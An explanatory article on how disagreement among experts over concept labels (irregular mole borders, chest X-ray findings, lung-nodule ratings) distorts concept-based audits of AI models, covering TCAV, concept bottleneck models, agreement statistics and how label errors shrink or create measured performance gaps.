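# Expert disagreement over concept labels and its effect on auditing AI systems

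## Concepts, expert labels and how agreement is measured

A concept audit examines an AI model and describes its behaviour in terms people already use. For example, a hypothetical model might use photographs of moles to determine whether to refer patients to a dermatologist. Its inputs are pixel values, but a list of influential pixels would tell a clinician very little. A concept audit might instead report that the model makes more mistakes on moles with an irregular border. "Irregular border" is a concept, meaning a property that people can name and that an audit uses to describe a model's inputs, behaviour or outputs. The concept vocabulary is the fixed list of concepts available to the experts and the audit.

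Auditors usually ask experts to decide which photographs show a concept such as an irregular border. A concept label is one dermatologist's statement that the concept is present, absent or present to some degree in one photograph. The reference label is the one the audit treats as correct. It may come from one expert, a vote, a discussion or, for some concepts, a laboratory test. Dermatologists often label the same mole differently, and a photograph they disagree on is a contested case. The audit's findings then depend on both the model and whose labels the auditors used.

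### Two forms of concept audit

Auditors can test a finished model without changing it. The simplest way is to sort the test photographs by concept label and compare error rates. If the referral model is wrong on 30% of moles with an irregular border and on 10% of the others, the gap is 20 percentage points.

A more elaborate test looks at the model's internal state. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced one such method, testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), and illustrated it by asking how much stripes matter when an image classifier recognises zebras. For the mole model, the auditors would collect photographs with irregular borders and a second set of random photographs, run both through the model, and record the activations (the numbers inside the network) at one layer. They would then fit a linear classifier that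 separates the two sets. The direction at right angles to its dividing surface, v, is the concept activation vector. For each photograph x, the sensitivity of the "refer" score to the concept is

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v

where a(x) is the layer's activations and h turns them into the "refer" score. S(x) is positive if a small push of the activations towards "irregular border" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of photographs in the "refer" class for which S(x) is positive.

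Even a random set of photographs yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the fitting, typically 500 times with fresh random photographs, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. This filters out meaningless vectors, but it can't detect a consistent fault in the examples. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector built from photographs of "CEO", the top three were pinstripes. If a dermatologist chose mostly dark moles as examples of irregular borders, the vector would point partly towards darkness.

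The alternative is to build the concepts into the model. A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts and then makes its final prediction from them alone. A function g turns the photograph x into a list of concept values, c = g(x), and a function f turns that list into the decision, y = f(c). In an intervention, a person replaces a predicted concept value with their own to see whether the decision changes.

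Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into a concept bottleneck model. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept and trained each unit to match the human labels. Developers can train the concept predictor g and the decision predictor f separately, train f on the output of g, or train both together on a weighted sum of the decision and concept errors. Koh and colleagues tested all three methods on knee x-rays, with ten concepts such as bone spurs, and on photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour. On the birds, the jointly trained version was slightly less accurate than an ordinary network, misidentifying the species in 19.9% of photographs against 17.5%. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary one.

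Reading the bird concepts out of the ordinary network after training got 9.3% of concept values wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models. A finished model may never have learned the concept that the auditors want to test. The bottleneck design avoids this problem, but it needs concept labels for training. A bad label therefore changes the model as well as distorting the audit report, whereas in a test of a finished model it distorts only the report.

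The design also doesn't guarantee that a concept score means what its name suggests. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on only the human concept labels for the same collection of bird photographs. The best classifier named the species correctly 37.5% of the time, while widely used concept models exceed 70%. Some of the difference may be real visual detail that a yes-or-no label leaves out. But when they restricted the concept predictor to small patches of the image, the species accuracy recoverable from the concept scores fell from 72% to 43%. Much of the information in the scores had come from elsewhere in the picture, so a score named "curved beak" can partly represent the species as a whole.

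### Majority labels and soft labels

Suppose five dermatologists label a mole and three of them mark an irregular border. The majority label, the answer most of the experts chose, is "present". The soft label records the share of experts who chose each answer, here 0.6 for "present". If all five mark an irregular border on a second mole, its majority label is also "present" and its soft label is 1.0. Majority labels are convenient because most audit methods expect a yes or a no, but they don't show that the experts disagreed about the first mole. Developers can also train models directly on soft labels.

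A value of 0.6 can reflect one person's uncertainty or disagreement between people. In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Raman and colleagues (2023) also let concepts take values between 0 and 1, but they asked individual people how probable it was that a concept applied. One dermatologist who is 60% sure that a concept applies produces the same value as five certain dermatologists who split three to two, but only the second case involves disagreement.

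A majority label, as the term is used here, requires several experts to label the same case. In the bird photographs, by contrast, one crowd worker labelled each image, and Koh and colleagues reduced the noise by voting across all images of a species. If more than half the crows had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. Saralajew and colleagues found that these species-level labels match the labels for individual photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the labels that workers had marked as definite raised the figure to just 84%, so the workers' own doubts explain little of the mismatch. Some legs that were out of view still received the species' typical colour, and the vote erased differences between males and females. Doing the same for moles would mean marking every melanoma as having an irregular border because most melanomas do.

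### Why experts disagree

Experts can disagree about a concept for at least four reasons, and the remedies differ.

Dermatologists may disagree about what an image of a mole shows. Hair may cover part of the mole's edge, or the photograph may be out of focus, and each dermatologist fills in the missing detail differently. Collins and colleagues give the example of a bird whose tail is hidden. A better photograph would settle many of these disagreements.

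Experts may also differ over what a term means. One dermatologist uses "irregular border" only for a notched outline, while a colleague also uses it for an edge that fades unevenly into the skin. Both see the same edge and would describe it the same way if they could write a full paragraph. A sharper photograph wouldn't help them agree. They need a shared definition, which they may have reasons to refuse. The same problem arises between people and models. In *Learning Interpretable Concept-Based Models with Human Feedback*, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2020) worried that a model's learned version of a concept such as "anxiety" might not match the clinician's. In their method, the user accepts or rejects each medical-record code that the model proposes for the concept. A code for "other insomnia" might improve the prediction, but a clinician could reasonably say that it isn't anxiety.

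Two experts can share a definition and still put the threshold in different places. Two dermatologists may both look for notches in a lesion's border, but one calls the border irregular at the first small notch and the other waits for several. Lage and Doshi-Velez note that medical researchers often define a condition by a threshold on a count of codes in the patient's record, and someone has to choose that threshold. Attitudes to risk can also affect where experts set it, since a dermatologist who dreads missing a melanoma has a reason to call a doubtful border irregular. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), a study of how physicians grade language models' medical answers, cites risk tolerance among the explanations that the dataset's creators gave for split grades.

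Finally, some labels are slips, as when the dermatologist means "absent" but clicks "present". Some of the bird labels also appear to be slips. Saralajew and colleagues show a photograph in which only the bird's head is visible, yet the worker labelled the body and tail.

A table of labels doesn't record why experts disagreed. In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) point out that scores differ both because raters perceive images differently and because they interpret the steps of the rating scale differently. They write that the usual agreement statistics are meaningful only under the assumption that everyone reads the scale the same way. That assumption is false when experts disagree about a definition or a threshold.

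### Raw agreement, kappa and rare concepts

Suppose two dermatologists, A and B, each label the same 100 photographs for "irregular border". Both mark it in 5 photographs, only A marks it in another 5, only B marks it in a further 5, and neither marks it in the remaining 85. They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 photographs, so raw agreement is 90%.

That sounds good, but most of it comes from moles that nobody would have marked. Each dermatologist marks 10% of the photographs. If they handed out their marks at random at that rate, both would mark a photograph 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10) and neither would 81% of the time (0.90 × 0.90). Chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how far the experts get beyond that:

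kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, suggest reading kappa in terms of disagreement, which is often easier. A and B disagree on 10% of photographs, which is 44% less than the 18% expected by chance.

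Agreement on positives leaves out the photographs that neither expert marked. It is twice the number of photographs both experts marked, divided by the total number of marks they made: 2 × 5 / (10 + 10) = 50%. When one dermatologist marks an irregular border, there is a 50% chance that the other does too. This figure is more relevant to an audit of how the model behaves on irregular borders.

The rarity of the concept mostly explains this result. The table compares the example with a more common concept on which the same two experts disagree about the same number of photographs. Its last row gives AC1, an alternative coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet that estimates chance agreement differently and is less sensitive to rarity.

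| | Rare concept | Common concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both experts mark it | 5 | 45 |
| Only A marks it | 5 | 5 |
| Only B marks it | 5 | 5 |
| Neither marks it | 85 | 45 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement on positives | 50% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

The same thing happens in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two veterinary ophthalmologists who examined 60 dogs and decided which were fit for breeding. They agreed on 88% of the left eyes, but kappa was 0.18 because nearly all the dogs passed. Agreement on the rare verdict, "not fit", was only 22%. When Kowalska and colleagues rebalanced the data so that the two verdicts were about equally common, but kept the seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77.

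The choice of coefficient can therefore change how strong the agreement appears. *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits* reports that one rater agreed with the senior rater on 91.2% of decisions about whether patients needed their catheters. Kappa was 0.63, which is rated "substantial", and AC1 was 0.885, which is rated "almost perfect". Kowalska and colleagues call the cut-offs for these ratings somewhat arbitrary, and Geijer and colleagues warn against comparing kappa values across studies. The four counts at the top of the table are harder to misread than any single coefficient.

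Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two experts. Fleiss' kappa covers more than two by averaging agreement over all pairs. As Vanbelle and colleagues explain, it is not an exact extension of Cohen's, because it computes chance agreement from the experts' pooled rate of marking, whereas Cohen's uses each expert's own rate. In the mole example the rates are equal, so both give 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha also uses the pooled rate and adds a small-sample correction, which here moves the result only from 0.444 to 0.447. Its main advantages are that it can be used when labels are missing and on any kind of scale, including ordered grades such as "none, slight, marked". Audits often need both, since busy experts rarely label every image.

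A mole can show several concepts at once, but standard kappas allow only one category per case. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* extends Fleiss' kappa to cases with several categories, or with categories nested inside one another. It also recommends checking kappa for each category separately, because the overall value can hide poor agreement on a particular category.

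None of these statistics can detect a mistake that everyone makes. If both dermatologists overlook irregular borders under body hair, those moles sit among the 85 that neither marked and count as agreement. When most experts fail to mark a concept in the same kind of case, this shared omission raises measured agreement.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Agreement statistics measure how much experts differ. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors published a scheme in 2021 for describing the form those differences take. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to the human labels used in AI tests, arranging them in a grid with a row for each annotator and a column for each case.

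Level noise is the spread between the rows' averages, which arises because some experts are stricter than others. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians each judge 20 recordings of fetal heart rate. Four call between 30% and 45% of the recordings abnormal, and the fifth calls 60% abnormal. Average kappa-type agreement is 0.45 among all five and 0.75 without the fifth. With only 20 recordings, though, the 95% confidence interval around 0.45 runs from 0.22 to 0.67.

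Pattern noise is disagreement that depends on the case. Two dermatologists may be equally strict on average, yet one marks irregular borders more often on the back and the other more often on the face. Dermatologists A and B from the worked example have no level noise, since each marks 10 photographs, but they agree on only half of their marks. An auditor who checked only whether the two were equally strict would miss this disagreement.

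Occasion noise is variation in one expert's judgments over time, caused by tiredness, haste or other passing conditions. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 14 studies, describes one in which surgeons judged the same written cases twice. In 12 of the 19 test cases, at least a fifth of the answers changed. The review follows Kahneman's scheme and classes occasion noise as a type of pattern noise, and a single round of labels isn't enough to separate the two. Borgohain and Mariathas could therefore estimate level noise in the physicians' grades from stable differences between physicians, but had to leave pattern and occasion noise together in the remainder. To separate them, auditors have to show the same experts some of the same images again weeks later, without telling them that the images are repeats.

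The kinds of noise correspond only loosely to the reasons for disagreement. A stricter threshold tends to produce level noise, a different definition tends to produce pattern noise, and slips mostly add occasion noise. Poor photographs can add to either pattern noise or occasion noise.

### How label errors shrink an audit finding

In the earlier example with a gap of 20 points, the model is wrong on 30% of moles that truly have an irregular border and on 10% of those that don't. The auditors see labels rather than the true borders, and two numbers describe how accurate those labels are. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of "present" labels that are right, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of "absent" labels that are right.

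Let PPV be 0.70 and NPV 0.95. Of the moles labelled "present", 70% have an irregular border and 30% don't. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the model's mistakes, the model's error rate in this group is a mixture: 0.70 × 30% + 0.30 × 10% = 24%. Among the moles labelled "absent" it is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 10% = 11%. The audit reports a gap of 13 points. In general, with e₁ and e₀ for the true error rates with and without the concept:

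error rate where the label is "present" = PPV × e₁ + (1 − PPV) × e₀

error rate where the label is "absent" = (1 − NPV) × e₁ + NPV × e₀

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

measured gap = (PPV + NPV − 1) × true gap

and 0.70 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.65, which turns 20 points into 13.

Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019) proved this relation in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, where they studied whether a model treats two groups of people alike when the records of group membership contain errors. The same algebra holds when the groups are images with and without a concept. If PPV and NPV add up to 1, the labels carry no information about the concept, and the measured gap is zero whatever the model does.

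Suppose A's labels were the truth and the audit used B's. B's PPV would be 5/10 and its NPV 85/90, so the formula's factor, PPV + NPV − 1, would be 0.44, the same as kappa. The two are equal whenever both experts mark a concept equally often. A gap of 20 points on A's labels would therefore appear as 9 points on B's, again provided that B's departures from A are unrelated to the model's mistakes.

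Labelling errors shrink measured differences most when a concept is rare. Suppose a dermatologist recognises 80% of irregular borders and correctly labels 95% of other moles as not having them. If half of all moles have irregular borders, a true gap of 20 points between moles with and without them appears as about 15. If 5% do, it appears as about 9, because there are so many ordinary moles that false alarms make up more than half of the "present" labels. The effect is well known in epidemiology. *Epidemiology, Public Health, and the Rhetoric of False Positives* gives the example of a workplace hazard that raises the risk of lung cancer by 50% and affects a fifth of workers. If 80% of exposed workers and 80% of unexposed workers are classified correctly, the increase appears to be only about 20%.

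All of this depends on the labelling errors being unrelated to the model's mistakes. Epidemiologists call such errors non-differential, and *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* defines the term as error rates that don't depend on the outcome. This condition will often fail for images, because a blurred photograph is hard for both the dermatologist and the model. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of moles whatever their border, so the true gap is zero. If the 30% of "present" labels that are wrong all fall on blurred photographs, where the model is wrong 40% of the time, its error rate in the "present" group is 0.70 × 10% + 0.30 × 40% = 19%. The audit would report a gap of about 9 points or more that has nothing to do with borders, so label errors can create false problems as well as hide real ones.

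If the condition does hold, auditors can undo the shrinkage by dividing 13 by 0.65, which gives 20. To do this they need to know PPV and NPV, which requires some way of finding out which labels are right. A later test can sometimes show this, as a biopsy can for melanoma, but no biopsy can establish whether a border is "irregular".

The formula holds only if each case has a true answer, which is doubtful when experts disagree about what the concept means. The dermatologist who counts fading edges as irregular and the colleague who doesn't may each apply their own definition without error. Yet each has a PPV or an NPV below 1 when measured against the other's definition, and the formula would count the difference as labeling error. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports a dispute of this kind among experts who rated the safety of AI responses about mental health.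 Their ratings diverged because they held different clinical philosophies, and the study concludes that averaging cannot resolve such a difference. An audit of the mole model would then have to report a separate gap for each definition of an irregular border, without treating either gap as a correction of the other.

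## Radiologists and the competing labels for chest X-rays and lung scans

In radiology, disagreement begins before anyone labels an image, because the main collections of chest X-rays use different lists of findings. Pehrson, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Clinicians’ Agreement on Extrapulmonary Radiographic Findings in Chest X-Rays*, note that CheXpert, from Stanford, has 14 labels, while PadChest has more than 180. ChestX-ray14, which developers use most often, deals mainly with the lungs and has no label for pacemakers, tubes or other devices. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, compared the lists of CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and one commercial classifier and found less than 50% overlap.

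A concept that is missing from the list can't appear in the audit's results. Suppose a model recognises a pneumothorax (air trapped around the lung, which can make the lung collapse) mainly by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. It would miss untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Auditors using CheXpert's labels could compare the model's errors with and without a device in the picture. With ChestX-ray14's labels, which don't include devices, they could report only that the model misses some cases of pneumothorax, and not the likely cause.

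Label lists can also contain two names for much the same thing. *Prevention is better than cure* (2023), a study of a Vietnamese X-ray collection, reports strong overlap between "consolidation" and "infiltration", and between "interstitial lung disease" and "pulmonary fibrosis". Two radiologists who see the same white patch can therefore pick different labels and count as disagreeing. The three radiologists who made 95% of the marks in that collection agreed on every label in only 46% of images. Overlapping names probably explain part of this disagreement, although agreement on every label is a strict test.

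Other labels require information that the image doesn't contain. Consolidation is the appearance of lung air spaces filled with fluid or other material, while pneumonia is an infection that can cause it. In *Performance and Agreement When Annotating Chest X-ray Text Reports*, annotators agreed on "infiltrate" but not on "pneumonia/infection", since a diagnosis of pneumonia also requires clinical information. A related study of the X-rays themselves, *Inter- and Intra-Observer Agreement When Using a Diagnostic Labeling Scheme*, found kappas from 0.40 to 0.99, with better agreement on labels that describe an appearance than on labels that interpret it. Auditors who use only descriptive terms will get more consistent labels, but a hospital may care more about how the model handles pneumonia than how it handles consolidation.

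### Votes on chest X-rays

Abdalla and Fine also examined how much radiologists agree when they use the same list of labels. Their data came from *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), in which eight radiologists each judged the same 500 X-rays for 14 classes. Raw agreement exceeded 90% for pneumothorax and support devices but was low for pneumonia and consolidation.

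To see how this affects reference labels, Abdalla and Fine repeatedly drew five of the eight radiologists at random and took their majority vote. For pneumonia and consolidation, the result depended heavily on who sat on the panel. There are 56 ways to choose five radiologists from eight. If three of the eight see pneumonia in an image, they win the vote only when all three are on the panel, which happens in 10 of the 56 cases, or 18%. If four see it, exactly half of the possible panels label it present, but a published test set contains only one panel's vote.

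The vote also hides how sure the radiologists were. According to *Multi-institution encrypted medical imaging AI validation without data sharing* (2021), they chose between "present", "uncertain likely", "uncertain unlikely" and "absent". The first two answers were then converted to "positive" and the other two to "negative". Three radiologists who answered "uncertain likely" can therefore outvote two who answered "absent", and the label is the same as if all five had answered "present". The conversion can also exaggerate disagreement, because it treats "uncertain likely" and "uncertain unlikely" as opposites, just like "present" and "absent".

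The high figure for pneumothorax should also be treated with some caution. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two radiologists who checked 120 images from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, another large public collection. Software had produced the original labels from written reports. Each radiologist agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels, and on about a fifth of the images only one of them agreed with the label. Pneumothorax, pneumonia and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) were among the findings they disagreed on most often. The study is small, and its results don't necessarily conflict with the high pneumothorax figure, because raw agreement on a rare finding comes mostly from images that nobody marked as showing it.

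The individual votes are more informative. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 500 CheXpert test images by how many of five radiologists chose the majority label. The counts below are calculated from its published proportions. The last column pools all pairs of radiologists.

| Finding | Images with majority label "present" | 3 of 5 marked it | 4 of 5 marked it | All 5 marked it | Agreement on positives |
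| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 72 | 73 | 6 | 49% |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 55 | 67 | 142 | 78% |
| Support devices | 261 | 29 | 74 | 158 | 86% |

All five radiologists saw an enlarged heart in only 6 of the 151 images with that label, but they all saw devices in 158 of the 261 images labeled for devices. Users of a dataset that publishes only majority labels can't see this difference in agreement.

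Discussion is the usual alternative to a vote. Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, compared single readers, majority votes and panel discussions on 1,100 chest X-rays, and argue for combining several readers' opinions. A discussion can correct an oversight, since one radiologist can point out a fracture that the others missed, but it still produces only one panel's answer. Elangovan and colleagues similarly point out that another adjudicator might have settled a tie differently, so auditors should treat the adjudicator's verdict as one more expert's opinion.

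### Findings outside the lungs

Pehrson and colleagues tested agreement on findings outside the lungs, such as fractures, enlarged hearts and implants. Six clinicians at three levels of experience labelled 100 chest X-rays from a Copenhagen hospital, then labelled them again at least three weeks later. Kappa, adjusted for rare findings, averaged 0.86 for the novices, 0.90 for the intermediate group and 0.91 for the experienced group, all "almost perfect" on the usual scale. Yet across all six clinicians, agreement that a finding was present averaged only 0.25, compared with 0.97 for agreement that one was absent.

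The adjustment explains much of the contrast. It sets chance agreement at 50% for any yes-or-no label, however rarely the experts mark the finding, which gives

adjusted kappa = 2 × observed agreement − 1

An adjusted value of 0.86 therefore means 93% raw agreement, and 0.91 means about 95%. Like raw agreement, the adjusted value is high whenever clinicians leave most images unmarked. For lymph node disease, a similar coefficient for all six clinicians was 0.92, even though no two of them marked it in the same image and agreement on positives was therefore zero. Agreement on positives was also zero for seven other labels.

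An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves where a finding is present needs the agreement on positives for each concept, along with the number of marks it is based on. For fractures, the coefficient for all six clinicians was 0.83, but agreement was only 0.26 on positives, compared with 0.96 on negatives. If one clinician's marks were the truth and another's served as the labels, and both marked fractures equally often, these two agreement figures would be the PPV and NPV from the earlier formula. The factor would be 0.26 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.22, so a true gap of 20 points in the model's error rate would appear as about 4 points, provided the label errors were unrelated to the model's mistakes.

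The second round of labels suggests that replacing the panel with one trusted expert wouldn't help much. When Pehrson and colleagues compared each clinician's two rounds, adjusted kappa averaged 0.94, but agreement on positives averaged only 0.38. Much of the disagreement therefore came from slips or from clinicians judging the same case differently on different occasions, rather than from stable differences in how they defined the findings.

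These averages are rough. The researchers had chosen the images for their lung findings, so clinicians used some labels only a few times, and a single mismatch could reduce agreement on positives to zero. Enlarged hearts were more common, and agreement on positives for them was 0.50, almost the same as the 49% among the CheXpert radiologists. For support devices it was 0.46, far below CheXpert's 86%. This may be because the Copenhagen scheme also had the narrower labels "correct placement" and "not correct placement", so clinicians who saw the same tube could label it differently.

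Pehrson and colleagues conclude that less experienced clinicians could annotate large datasets adequately. Adjusted kappa supports this, but agreement on positives is more mixed. For the label "normal", positive agreement was 0.27 among novices, 0.67 in the intermediate group and 0.65 among experienced clinicians.

### Rating lung nodules

Most chest X-ray labels record whether a finding is present. The Lung Image Database Consortium instead asked radiologists to use graded scales to describe what they saw. Its public collection, LIDC-IDRI, contains 1,018 CT scans from 1,010 patients. Up to four radiologists outlined each nodule (a small, roundish spot in the lung) of at least 3 mm and rated its appearance and how likely it was to be cancer. They read each scan alone and then again with their colleagues' marks in view, but were not required to agree. *The Lung Image Database Consortium (LIDC)*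 (2007), an evaluation of this procedure, found that the second reading improved agreement, but that radiologists still disagreed substantially, even over which spots were nodules.

Because the collection keeps each radiologist's ratings, researchers can measure disagreement for each attribute. *Measuring interobserver disagreement in rating diagnostic characteristics of pulmonary nodule* reports the following averages, where a higher value means more disagreement.

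| Attribute | What the radiologists rated | Mean disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal structure | Soft tissue, fluid, fat or air | 0.005 |
| Calcification | Pattern of calcium, or none | 0.039 |
| Texture | From hazy to solid | 0.135 |
| Spiculation | Spikes along the edge | 0.162 |
| Lobulation | Rounded bulges along the edge | 0.194 |
| Malignancy | Suspicion of cancer | 0.214 |
| Sphericity | Roundness | 0.217 |
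| Margin | Sharpness of the edge | 0.223 |
| Subtlety | Difficulty of spotting the nodule | 0.234 |

Radiologists disagree least about internal structure and calcification, two attributes that hardly vary. Shen, Han and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Deep Hierarchical Semantic Convolutional Neural Network*, dropped internal structure from their model because radiologists had rated almost every nodule as soft tissue. In their sample, 88% of the nodule annotations were labelled "no calcification". High agreement on these attributes doesn't show that radiologists can recognise the exceptions. Margin is a harder test because sharp and blurred edges are both common, and disagreement about it is among the highest.

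The figures for spiculation and lobulation have a further problem. The Cancer Imaging Archive, which distributes the scans, warns that five sites used inconsistent rating systems for these two attributes in about 100 of the first 399 cases. An earlier version of the notice dates the discovery to early 2009. Suppose one site used 1 for "no spikes" and 5 for "marked spikes", while another used the reverse. Two radiologists who saw the same smooth edge would enter 1 and 5. Their ratings would count as the largest possible disagreement, and the average of 3 would wrongly describe the nodule as moderately spiky.

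Later publications differ on which end of the scale means absent. Shen and colleagues print it with 1 as "marked" and 5 as "none". Dong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Human and AI collaboration for pulmonary nodule segmentation*, treat 1 as absent and higher scores as present. An auditor who applied the wrong version would label smooth nodules as spiculated throughout the dataset, and agreement between the radiologists would look just as high.

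Researchers have dealt with the faulty ratings in different ways. Shen and colleagues describe the affected cases as an indeterminate subset and leave spiculation and lobulation, two concepts that doctors associate with cancer, out of their model. Mehta, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Lung Nodule Classification Using Biomarkers, Volumetric Radiomics and 3D CNNs*, kept both attributes but excluded the scans in the initial release. This removed a fault in roughly 100 scans but cut their data by about a third, from 6,859 nodules to 4,505.

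### From ratings to labels

Researchers convert these ratings into yes-or-no labels by different rules, so the same ratings can produce opposite labels. Dong and colleagues count any spiculation score from 2 to 5 as present and use a majority vote. Hussein, Kandel and colleagues (2018), in *Lung and Pancreatic Tumor Characterization in the Deep Learning Era*, average the radiologists' scores and, for training with yes-or-no labels, split them at the midpoint of the scale. If four radiologists rate a nodule 1, 2, 2 and 4, Dong and colleagues' rule labels it spiculated because three of the four scores are at least 2, but Hussein and colleagues' rule labels it not spiculated because the average, 2.25, is below the midpoint of 3.

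The same thing happens with suspicion of cancer. Shen and colleagues average the radiologists' scores and call a nodule malignant only if the average is at least 4. Hussein and colleagues call it malignant if the average is above 3 and benign if it is below 3, and they remove nodules that average exactly 3. A nodule rated 3, 3, 3 and 4 averages 3.25, so Shen and colleagues would label it benign and Hussein and colleagues would label it malignant, even though three of the four radiologists called it indeterminate.

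These choices affect any comparison across hospitals. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, 24.5% of the LIDC-IDRI nodules in their training set and 20.0% of those in their validation set were spiculated. The shares were 71.6% and 60.0% in their two outside test sets, where two radiologists had answered yes or no and settled disagreements by discussion. The rule counts every score from 2 upwards as spiculated, which raises the LIDC-IDRI shares, so it doesn't explain why they are lower. The patients may have differed, or the radiologists may have applied different thresholds. If a model did worse on spiculated nodules in one of the outside sets, an auditor couldn't tell whether the model had failed on the concept it was trained on or the radiologists had used the same name for a different concept.

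The problem is old. *An analysis of early studies released by the Lung Imaging Database Consortium* found that the measured performance of a nodule detector depended on which estimate of the truth researchers used to score it.

### What disappears with the contested nodules

Hussein and colleagues started with 1,340 nodules that at least three radiologists had rated. They removed the 196 with an average malignancy score of 3 "to account for malignancy indecision among radiologists", which left 635 benign and 509 malignant nodules.

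However, an average rating of 3 doesn't always mean that the radiologists were undecided. Four ratings of 3 produce it when they agree that the scan doesn't settle the matter, but so do two ratings of 1 and two of 5, when they are confident and contradict each other. The rule removes both kinds of nodule. It keeps a nodule with ratings of 1, 1, 4 and 5, which averages 2.75 and enters the test set as benign although half the radiologists suspected cancer. The remaining 1,144 nodules therefore include contested cases. The requirement of at least three readers had already removed spots that only one or two radiologists took for nodules.

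An audit of the remaining nodules can't give the model's error rate on the full set. Suppose the model is wrong on 10% of the 1,144, and biopsies later establish the truth for all 1,340. The overall error rate could be anything from 8.5%, if the model was right about every removed nodule, to 23%, if it was wrong about all of them. The range can be wider for a single concept. If 300 nodules are spiculated and 80 of them were removed, an error rate of 10% on the other 220 could mean anything from 7% to 34% on all 300.

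The audit also loses the nodules that would best show which concepts the model uses. Signs of cancer tend to occur together. Hussein and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 93% of nodules with ragged edges and 97% of densely spiculated ones were malignant. When a nodule has spikes, bulges and a ragged edge, a model can reach the right answer from any of these signs, and the auditor can't easily tell which one it used. A nodule that has marked spikes but otherwise looks harmless would reveal more. Such nodules are likely to receive middling or divided scores, so the filter is likely to remove a disproportionate number of them. An auditor could then conclude that the model handles spiculated nodules well without noticing that it classifies all of them as malignant.

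Whether removing middling cases makes a model look better depends on how auditors score it. Hussein and colleagues counted a predicted malignancy score as correct if it fell within one point of the radiologists' average, and their best model achieved 91%. By that measure, a model could score perfectly on the 196 removed nodules by answering "3" every time.

Even if every nodule were restored, the audit would compare the model with radiologists' suspicions, because the true diagnoses are unknown for the dataset as a whole. The radiologists who rated the spikes also rated the likelihood of cancer. Mehta and colleagues found that a model using only the radiologists' descriptions predicted their malignancy ratings better than one that also used the scans. They suggest that cognitive bias may have contributed, since a radiologist who already suspects cancer may be more likely to see spikes. A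 finding that spiculation drives the model's malignancy score could then reflect the radiologists' habits as much as the biology of tumours.

Hidden uncertainty in reference labels can mislead buyers of AI tools. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz Assaf (2021) followed managers who tried out AI tools, none of which met expectations in practice. When the managers looked for an explanation, they discovered how uncertain the expert judgements behind the tools' reference labels were.

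### Results by level of agreement

There is a reasonable case for setting contested images apart, because a model can't show much skill against a label that other radiologists reproduce only about two times in three. Elangovan and colleagues model an expert's label as the toss of a biased coin, so if three of five radiologists chose the majority label, another radiologist should match it about 60% of the time. Three further radiologists labelled the CheXpert images. On the three-to-two splits, they matched the majority in 66% of cases for enlarged hearts, 62% for lung opacity and 67% for devices. On unanimous images, they matched the label in 96% to 98% of cases.

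Elangovan and colleagues report contested images separately instead of deleting them. They use F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of a reader's marks that are right with the share of labelled findings that the reader marks. For support devices, Google's Gemini 3 Preview scored 0.75 and the radiologists 0.72 on images where the vote split three to two. On unanimous images, the model scored 0.76 and the radiologists 0.98. An audit of contested images alone would have rated the model as highly as the radiologists and missed the large gap on unanimous images. The evidence for that gap is solid because those images include 158 devices.

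The results for enlarged hearts are much weaker evidence, though they look equally striking. Gemini 3 scored 0.66 and the radiologists 0.68 on all 500 images, compared with 0.35 and 0.70 on the unanimous ones. Only six unanimous images showed an enlarged heart, so missing one more would lower the share that the model finds by 17 percentage points. Restricting the test to unanimous images would also reduce the share of images with an enlarged heart from 30% to 4%. An auditor can see this weakness only if the report gives the number of positive images at each level of agreement, as Elangovan and colleagues recommend.

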